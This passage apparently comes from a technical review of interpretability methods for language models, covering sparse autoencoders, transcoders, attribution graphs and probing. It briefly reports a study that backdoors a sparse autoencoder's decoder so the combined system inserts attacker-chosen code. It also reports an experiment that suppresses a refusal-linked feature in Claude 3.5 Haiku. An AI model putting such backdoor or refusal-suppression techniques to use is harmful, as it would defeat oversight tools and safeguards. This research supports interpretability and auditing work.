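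More runs helped only a little. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many of these had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a label score of 0.87, but the feature matched to it in another dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and a quite different label. A good label therefore does not show that a feature will reappear in another dictionary, and a single dictionary probably misses many features that a person could understand.

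The amount of disagreement depends on the dictionaries' design and training. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller dictionaries, in those trained for longer, and in those that used ReLU with a sparsity penalty instead of TopK. In one pair that Shi and colleagues cite, each dictionary had only 3,072 features, and 94% of the features in one had a close match in the other. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, but according to Shi and colleagues, one of the three kinds of dictionary in that paper learned different features with each seed.

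Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 to find out which features reappear. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing repeatable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unrepeatable ones. The unrepeatable features were more often about fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters. Using only the features' labels, GPT-5 sorted them into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

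Training several dictionaries therefore helps researchers decide which features to take seriously. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would almost never reach a similarity of 0.7, so a feature that keeps reappearing must reflect something in the activations. But the model may not have learned it, because a random network's activations also have structure that a dictionary could find repeatedly.

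### Evidence that features affect behaviour

Some individual features clearly affect the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions with 100% accuracy. Adding a harmful intention to the questions lowered accuracy to 48.1%, and suppressing a single feature associated with refusal raised it to 93%. The report did not test broadly for side effects, so suppressing the feature may also have changed other behaviour.

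*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used a task whose mechanism in GPT-2 researchers already understood fairly well. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". The experimenters tried to change details such as the names by removing a few features from an activation and adding a few from another sentence's activation. They compared the effect with that of replacing the whole activation with the other sentence's. They chose the features without looking at their labels, so the test did not depend on anyone's interpretation of them.

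The dictionaries contained interpretable features for the task, but gave less control than dictionaries built from labelled examples. Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary with a frozen random decoder did much worse than both. Learned directions made a clear difference on this test, but not on the version of RAVEL that Korznikov and colleagues used.

The strongest case for the labels comes from a method called SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues published in 2025. They trained a classifier to identify people's professions from short texts, using data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. The classifier could therefore succeed by relying on gender. The experimenters identified the dictionary features that most affected its answers, and a person read through them and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession. They then tested the classifier on balanced data.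 Shi and colleagues give its accuracy on the worst-performing group:

| Treatment | Pythia 70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Same number of random features off | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Features judged irrelevant off | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Same, then classifier retrained | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 91.9% | 93.1% |

The person had to understand the features well enough to choose the right ones, and their choices improved the classifier's answers. Random features are a fairly weak baseline, though, since many of them may have had little influence on this task. Repeating the experiment with Korznikov and colleagues' frozen dictionaries would show how much of the improvement depends on learned features.

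## Can a replacement model reach the right outputs by a different computation?

A replacement model can reproduce every output of the underlying model, and every layer's activations, by a different series of steps. Researchers have demonstrated this in small networks whose true computation they know. The evidence is less direct in real language models, because nobody knows their true computation.

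### From activations to computation

An SAE describes what an activation contains. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that such a description may be inconvenient but won't mislead, as long as its features make sense and explain the activation. Explaining a model with a transcoder assumes more, because the transcoder stands in for a step of the computation. It can produce a layer's outputs by a method the layer doesn't use, just as two programs can sort the same list by different methods. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement uses the same mechanism as the part it replaces.

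Researchers accept this risk because SAEs are awkward for tracing how one feature affects another. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with MLP layers, which process each position separately. Shi and colleagues explain that one feature's effect on another through an MLP layer depends on the layer's non-linear function and on the particular input. A transcoder's features bypass that function, so one feature's effect on a later one reduces mostly to multiplication and addition.

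A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP layer and writes only to that layer's output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can write to the output of its own layer and of every later one. If x^ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, the features a^ℓ and the predicted MLP outputs ŷ^ℓ are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ),

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^{1→ℓ} a¹ + … + W_dec^{ℓ→ℓ} a^ℓ.

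Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖W_dec,i‖ aᵢ),

where y^ℓ is the true MLP output and the second sum runs over all the features. ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of feature i's decoder vectors for all layers, joined end to end. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features.

Cross-layer features give simpler explanations because models often repeat the same information layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed those steps into features in layer 1.

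Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer model in this way. With their largest cross-layer transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They left out prompts that the original model got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Some of the disagreement comes from accumulated errors, because the transcoder was trained on the original model's activations but in the replacement model receives activations that already contain its own errors.

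### An exact match by construction

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model that matches the original exactly. They freeze the attention weights, and the factors the model uses to rescale its activations, at the values the original model computed on that prompt. They also add an error term to each MLP layer's predicted output,

e^ℓ = y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ.

Adding the error term e^ℓ to the transcoder's prediction ŷ^ℓ gives the layer's true output y^ℓ, whatever the transcoder predicted. If the true value is 5 and the transcoder predicts 3, the error term is 2. If a useless transcoder predicts 100, the error term is −95 and the sum is still exactly 5. The match is therefore no evidence that the transcoder's features are right.

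The local replacement model is the basis for an attribution graph, a diagram of how the prompt led to the output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the value

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t},

where a_s is the source's activity and w_{s→t} is the weight connecting them. If a feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5, it adds 1 to the target's score. Freezing the attention makes these contributions add up exactly to the target's score before its threshold. The full graph is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes. This typically cuts their number by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%.

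The influence of the error terms is more informative than the exact match. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt's tokens, compared with 37% for per-layer transcoders. The rest started at error terms, which nobody can interpret. On a scrambled request for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the experimenters couldn't trace why the model refused.

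Frozen attention leaves another gap, because the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the right year for the end of the Second World War from three options, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)". The graph did not show how the model picked 1945, a step that seems to have happened in the attention layers.

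*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds that nobody can calculate a model's output from an attribution graph alone. The graph records how strongly one node influenced another on one prompt, but not the rule that determines that influence on other prompts.

### Memorising a point the model never memorised

Olah's example is simple enough to check by hand. The underlying model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

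|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

The transcoder's training inputs are random lists in which each number is either zero or somewhere between −1 and 1. With these inputs, the transcoder recovers the model's own neurons almost exactly. Olah then replaced about 5% of the inputs with copies of a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed an extra feature that responds to p and outputs p,

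p · ReLU(λ p·x − b).

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the input p gives ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, so the feature outputs p exactly. Sparsity pressure favours this memorising feature because describing p with the model's own neurons takes three active features instead of one. The ordinary features for those three numbers also shifted so that p did not activate them. The amount the transcoder memorised depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity pressure.

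The underlying model treats p like any other input, so anyone who took the transcoder to describe the model would wrongly conclude that the model had memorised p. This mistake would be hard to spot in a language model, since language models do memorise some texts.

The two mechanisms respond differently to small changes in the input. If the first number in p falls to 0.9, the true output begins (0.9, 1, 1), but the memorising feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The Jacobian, J, is the table of slopes of each output with respect to each input. For these three numbers, the true Jacobian at p has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising feature's Jacobian has ones everywhere.

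Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty for the difference,

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²_F,

which sums the squared differences between entries and comes to 6 here. Calculating every entry would be very expensive in a large model, so Olah estimates the penalty from the two Jacobians' effects on random vectors. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, though the ordinary features for the three numbers remained slightly distorted.

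A transcoder can evade the penalty by adding features with large weights and very negative biases. These features have steep slopes but are barely active, so they improve the Jacobian match with little loss of sparsity. An exact match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that it also uses for other concepts, its Jacobian will contain many small slopes unrelated to the active concept, and a perfect match would copy them too. Olah describes all of this as preliminary work that deserves low confidence.

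### Skipping a step

Olah expected there to be limits on how unfaithful a transcoder could be, because it has to match the model's activations after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to have the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder weakens this constraint, since it can calculate a later layer's output directly from an early layer's input.

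*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates the problem with a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and the researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer calculates

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1),

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

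and the second combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a and c are true and b and d are false, then e = g = 1, f = h = 0 and i = 1. If only one XOR is true, then e + f + g + h = 1 and i = 0.

After training on all 16 possible inputs, both kinds of transcoder reproduced every output of both layers. The per-layer version also used the right steps, since its second-layer features read only e, f, g and h. The cross-layer version used eight first-layer features as a lookup table, including one for each of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and its second-layer features never activated. The first-layer features wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at the same time. A certified bound on the transcoder's errors would not reveal this different computation, because the transcoder made no errors on these inputs.

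Training favors the lookup table because of the sparsity penalty. When the expression is true, the faithful description needs three active features, one for each XOR and one for the answer. If each has an activity and a decoder length of 1, and c = 1, the penalty is 3 × tanh(1), or about 2.28. A single lookup feature that writes all three values has a decoder length of √3, so its penalty is tanh(√3), or about 0.94. Once a feature is active, writing to another layer adds little to the penalty.

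The researchers suggested penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to, but had not tested this. In the Boolean example, this change would raise the lookup feature's combined decoder length from 1.73 to 2.41, which is still below the faithful description's total of 3.

### GPT-2 and Gemma 2

The researchers then looked for signs of the same shortcut in language models. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 and found that the first layer of the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer version had similar numbers throughout. For Gemma 2 2B, they used transcoders published by others and measured how much each layer contributed to the most likely next token. Nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers in the cross-layer transcoder, while it built up steadily with depth in the per-layer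 ones.

We would expect this shift of activity towards the early layers if cross-layer transcoders skip steps, but also if they work as intended. They are meant to represent repeated information with a single feature where it first appears, which also moves activity towards the early layers.

An example from the MIT software licence is more informative. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". The per-layer graph included features that promote forms of "sell" and others that promote present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The present-tense features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Setting them to moderately negative values changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up.

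The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these verb features and made it look as if the model had simply memorised the licence. That could be mostly right, since nobody knows the true computation. But the experiment on the invented licence shows that the verb features can affect predictions when there is no memorised text to recall.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their Copenhagen example. The per-layer graph contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other over several layers. If this also happens in the underlying model, the shorter cross-layer graph leaves out part of the model's mechanism.

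### Layers that correct each other's errors

Matching outputs can also conceal errors that cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of a small language model and trained the transcoders together to match the model's final predictions. In some runs, each transcoder read the original model's activations. In others, it read activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. A faithful set should work about equally well in both conditions. These are the increases in prediction loss for per-layer transcoders:

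| Activations read in training | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| With earlier errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

The transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors, and the compensation failed when the pattern of errors changed. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same weakness. Ameisen and colleagues trained theirs to match each layer's output instead of the final prediction, which gave the transcoders less opportunity to compensate.

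Bushnaq and colleagues developed an alternative method that divides the model's own weights into simple parts and requires the unused parts to be removable in any combination. When they kept all the parts the method marked as used, loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition. That increase varied less across conditions than it did with transcoders, but it was larger than the best transcoders' increase in the condition they were trained for. The method isn't fully reliable either, since a long enough search found combinations of parts marked as unused whose removal drastically changed the output.

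Matching outputs are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks something. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares circuits in language models of four sizes and reports that the smallest lacked one kind of circuit. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 98.7% of tokens, which the paper takes to rule out transcoder quality as an explanation. But the Boolean transcoder matched its model on 100% of inputs even though it lacked the second step entirely.

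A tool's output can also change while the features it reports stay the same. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, altered only an SAE's decoder. This left the features for any given activation unchanged but made the combined model and SAE insert code chosen by the attacker.

### Does the route matter if the answers agree?

Some researchers argue that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. On this view, a lookup table that always gave the model's answers would be a perfectly good explanation. The opposing view is that the method of computation matters in itself, so a useful explanation should distinguish a model that multiplies by repeated addition from one that uses long multiplication, even if both always give the correct answer.

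The Boolean network can make the disagreement more precise. A simplified shortcut needs one feature for each true combination, such as

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

for a and c true and b and d false. The sum of the four features equals i for all 16 inputs, and in fact for any inputs between −1 and 1. But the two methods still differ in other ways:

| Test | Original network | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
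| a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 2, b = −1, c = 1, d = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First input again, with e held at 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, an unusual input exposes the shortcut, which supports the objection's choice of test. The third row shows why new inputs aren't enough. If nobody submits a number larger than 1, the shortcut predicts every answer correctly but still mispredicts what happens when someone edits the network. Developers who want to remove a behaviour by switching off an intermediate step need to predict the effect of that edit correctly. The objection is more persuasive if "new inputs" also covers changes to the model's internal state.

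### Testing a graph in the original model

The best defence of attribution graphs is that researchers can test them. If a graph implies that changing a feature will have certain effects, researchers can make that change in the underlying model and see whether those effects occur. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have identified Texas first or learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. In the longer one, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

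Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before testing them. They then suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led the model to give answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

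That answer is strong evidence for the longer route. If the model had relied only on a direct association between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas with California should have made no difference. But the experiment doesn't show how much the longer route normally contributes, since the direct route was also present. Some swaps needed stronger changes, particularly when the replacement wasn't a US state, and strong changes can put a model into states it would never reach on its own.

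Some of the internal effects were certain to appear because the method holds MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer and freezes attention patterns, so the direct effect of one feature on another within that range follows from the weights. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether the later, indirect effects occur. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which these technicalities don't affect.

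More systematic tests gave mixed results. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph and measured how much later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for nearby layers than for a long chain, unless someone has tested the chain itself. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes.

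### Neurons in disguise

Transcoders may be most faithful where they copy the model's own neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published per-layer transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They looked for neuron features, whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, these made up 6% to 37% of the features but 58% to 83% of all feature activity, with the highest shares in the largest model.

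They also compared Jacobians, as Olah had proposed. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP layer's was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone scored about the same, while the remaining features alone scored about 0.05. Two transcoders with 32,000 features each, trained with different random seeds, had 9,800 features in common, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. Increasing the size to a million features raised the number in common to only about 22,000.

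The neuron features also affect behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the features that matched a known set of arithmetic neurons cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. In another test, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only each layer's most active neurons and trained a simple linear correction for the output. The resulting replacement model matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

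The other features may still be useful. The Jacobian describes only small changes, and Olah gives reasons not to expect a perfect match even from a good transcoder. Transcoders were also much better than neurons at isolating specific two-word phrases. The best-matching feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", the active neurons included three that each respond to several unrelated things, and the transcoder combined neurons like these into features specific to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are still unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

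## Does a successful probe show what the model uses?

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the property the probe detects. A better test is to remove the property and check whether the model's output changes, provided the removal is complete. Probes avoid one weakness of replacement models because they read the original activations without replacing them. But a researcher chooses the property and trains the probe to find it, so the probe's accuracy depends on the labels, the training examples and the probe's capacity to learn, as well as on the model.

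### Decodable, usable and used

A linear probe multiplies the activation h by a matrix of learned weights A, adds learned constants b, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(Ah + b).

The matrix has one row for each possible label. With two labels, a single direction w is enough, and the probe outputs "yes" when w·h + b is above zero.

People cite high probe accuracy in support of three different claims. The weakest is that the property is decodable, meaning some classifier can recover it from the activations. A stronger claim is that the model represents the property in a usable form, so later layers could read it with simple operations. The strongest is that the model's output depends on it.

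Suppose a layer's activation is (u, v), where each number is 1 or −1 at random, and the property is whether the two match. A classifier that multiplies them decodes the property perfectly, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. If the next layer produces (u, v, uv), the property is now in a usable form, and a linear probe can decode it perfectly by reading the last number. But if the model's output is just u, changing uv has no effect on the output, so the probe is decoding a property that the model doesn't use.

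The topic probes that researchers used to check sparse autoencoders could likewise show only that a text's topic was still decodable.

### Control tasks

One baseline for a probe is to run it on a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed keeping the network and randomising the labels instead. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and used that label in every sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising one for each word. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

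For example, suppose a test text has 100 words, 95 of which also appeared in the training text. A probe that works as a lookup table gets those 95 right on the control task. It might get only 85 right on the real task, because words like "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. This probe reaches 85% accuracy just by remembering words, and its selectivity is 85 − 95 = −10 points. If another probe scores 95% on the real task and 30% on the control task, memorising cannot explain most of its success.

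Hewitt and Liang found that probes with nearly equal accuracy could differ greatly in selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which makes memorising easier.

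If so, control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They used two ordinary probes and a prompting method that learns 200 vectors, places them before the text, and has GPT-2 itself produce the label.

| Method | Parts of speech, trained GPT-2 | Random labels, trained GPT-2 | Parts of speech, random GPT-2 | Random labels, random GPT-2 |
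|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Control accuracy fell for every method when the weights were random, so it cannot measure the probe alone. Prompting also ranks differently under the two null comparisons. It has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, but it looks best when compared with the random network, where it barely beat always guessing the most common part of speech.

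The ordinary probes rank in the same order on both comparisons. This fits the argument in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls. Prompting is probably the exception because it works through GPT-2's own layers and fails when they are randomised. That failure is therefore weak evidence that prompting learns little by itself.

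### Is a stronger probe just a better estimate?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

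H(T) is the uncertainty about T before seeing the representation R, H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and H_q(T | R) is the average prediction loss of a probe q. No probe's average loss can be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting a probe's loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the best probe's loss on BERT's activations was 0.23 bits, so the activations carry at least about 3.38 bits. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.50 bits would have given a valid but looser bound of 3.11 bits.

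Under this definition, a perfect probe would teach us about English instead of BERT. Different sentences almost certainly give different activations, so in principle one could recover the exact sentence from the activations. Processing a sentence also cannot add information to it. BERT's activations must therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, though they did not define ease of extraction themselves. This gives researchers a reason to use simple probes again, because if only a large network can recover a property, the model's next layer probably cannot extract it either. Success with a simple probe is therefore better evidence that a property is in a usable form, although a strong probe is better for showing that the property is decodable.

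The argument also implies that probes need a comparison with the text itself. For this comparison, Pimentel and colleagues used fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's activations gave higher estimates of information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and the gain in English was 0.16 bits.

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used a similar baseline when trying to decode the route that a language model had not chosen in small symbolic environments. The probe scored 2.0%, while the baseline, which used only the text and the model's choice, scored 19.5%. Sion also found that a probe could sometimes identify the unchosen route by detecting the chosen one and ruling it out.

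Some probes predict a property more accurately than classifiers that see only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a user's request would require. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right about the targeted property 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for text-only classifiers. This is good evidence that the property is easier to read from the model's activations than from the text, but it does not show that the model uses that information.

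### Information the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense on new sentences, where guessing would be right half the time. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

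Much of this came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started with random word vectors, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and almost equal. Automatic parsing selected the past-tense pairs and made some mistakes, so a little variation in tense may have remained.

A second experiment avoided that problem. The networks had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the experimenters inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but probes could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information. A network with spare capacity may keep traces of its input because nothing in training pushes it to remove them.

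### Removing the property

To test whether a model's output depends on a property, researchers can remove it and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with a method called iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear probe, removes the probe's direction w from every activation,

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w,

and then trains a new probe on what is left. It repeats these steps until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. When there are several labels, each round removes several directions.

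Removing any directions can damage a model, so they also removed the same number of random ones. They removed directions from BERT's last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. With nothing removed, BERT was right 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
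| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Part-of-speech information clearly matters here, since removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. The starts and ends of phrases were also easy to decode, but removing that information did no harm. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage.

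Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from removing it. They compared only six properties, so this is weak evidence about probes in general. The contrast between parts of speech and phrase boundaries is more convincing.

Even that contrast depends on the task. In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the experimenters hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it predicts a hidden word from context. It may also use them in earlier layers, which removing the information from the last layer cannot show.

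Removing one property can also remove others correlated with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. This restored most of the lost accuracy for parts of speech, but for grammatical relations accuracy reached only 73.8%, so removing those relations had probably destroyed other information too.

### Removing one direction is not enough

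As a shortcut, many studies remove only the direction that the first probe found. They treat a large drop in performance as evidence that the model depends on the property, and no drop as evidence that it does not. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the property is usually still present after the removal.

Suppose a network stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second copy. The model also fails if later layers use the first copy, even though h still contains y, but it is unaffected if they use the second, even though it needs y.

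Jiang tested this on small networks of five types: transformers, two versions of a newer design called Mamba, and two older recurrent designs. Each had four layers, with activations of 128 numbers, and learned one of three tasks:

- Parity: say whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- S₃: track the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements.
- Dyck: say how many brackets are currently open.

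Jiang removed one direction from the activations and trained a new probe on the result. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. For Mamba on parity, accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after. In the bracket task, removing one direction reduced the networks' accuracy by up to about a third, although the number of open brackets was still fully decodable.

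Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, up to a limit of 100. The table gives the share of above-chance task accuracy that some of the networks lost:

| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Chance | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 46% | 0% |
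| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 97% | 0% |
| S₃, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 98% | 2% |
| Dyck, transformer | 100 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 93% | 59% |

On parity and S₃, removing a single direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%, so Jiang concludes that the networks need information that had seemed irrelevant. The size of that contrast is uncertain because an appendix reports much larger drops from removing a single direction on parity for two of the networks, 19% and 32%.

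Some of the large losses are also weaker evidence than they look. The LSTM, one of the recurrent networks, lost almost all its accuracy, although a new probe could still read parity 86% of the time after the removal. By Jiang's own argument, the removal left the information available, and the damage may come from disturbing the form in which the network reads it. Most of the parity and S₃ tests used the last layer, where the value being removed is the answer and little remains except the output step. Removing the answer at that point would almost certainly make a network fail, however it had computed it.

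The finding about single directions doesn't depend on these cases. The check takes only one more probe, but it is harder to pass in larger models. Jiang repeated the experiment on Pythia 160M and Mamba 130M, removing up to 256 directions, and only 4 of 16 runs brought the probe down to chance. Even complete removal eliminates only what a linear probe can read. In one parity run, linear probes fell to chance after 23 directions were removed, but the network lost no accuracy, so it may have used a non-linear form of the same information.

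### A better score with worse answers

Internal measures other than accuracy can also mislead. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Before answering, these models generate a few internal vectors, called latents, which are meant to work like a mental picture of the relevant part of the image. Training pushes each latent towards a target computed from that part. Developers often also use the cosine similarity between latent and target as a measure of quality.

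Zhang and colleagues trained five versions of one model on the same data. The baseline had a similarity of 0.555 and answered 70.2% of questions correctly on a visual search test. A version that built its latents in two stages had a higher similarity, 0.777, but answered only 57.1% correctly.

The reported correlation between similarity and accuracy across the five versions is −0.94, almost entirely because the two staged versions differ from the other three. Among those three, accuracy rose slightly with similarity. The experiment therefore shows that similarity can rise while accuracy falls sharply, but not that the two generally move in opposite directions.

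They also tested whether the models used their latents, by replacing them with zeros, adding noise, or swapping in latents from another question. None of these changes moved accuracy by more than about four percentage points, or eight of the 191 questions. A linear probe predicted the answer from the latents 33% to 42% of the time, about as often as always choosing the most common answer would have been right (37%). The probe was right 49% to 69% of the time when it was given the activation just before the answer instead. The models seem to have reached their answers mostly without the latents. Training on the latents still changed the models, because it adjusted weights that the rest of the computation also uses.

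### Probes that respond to layout

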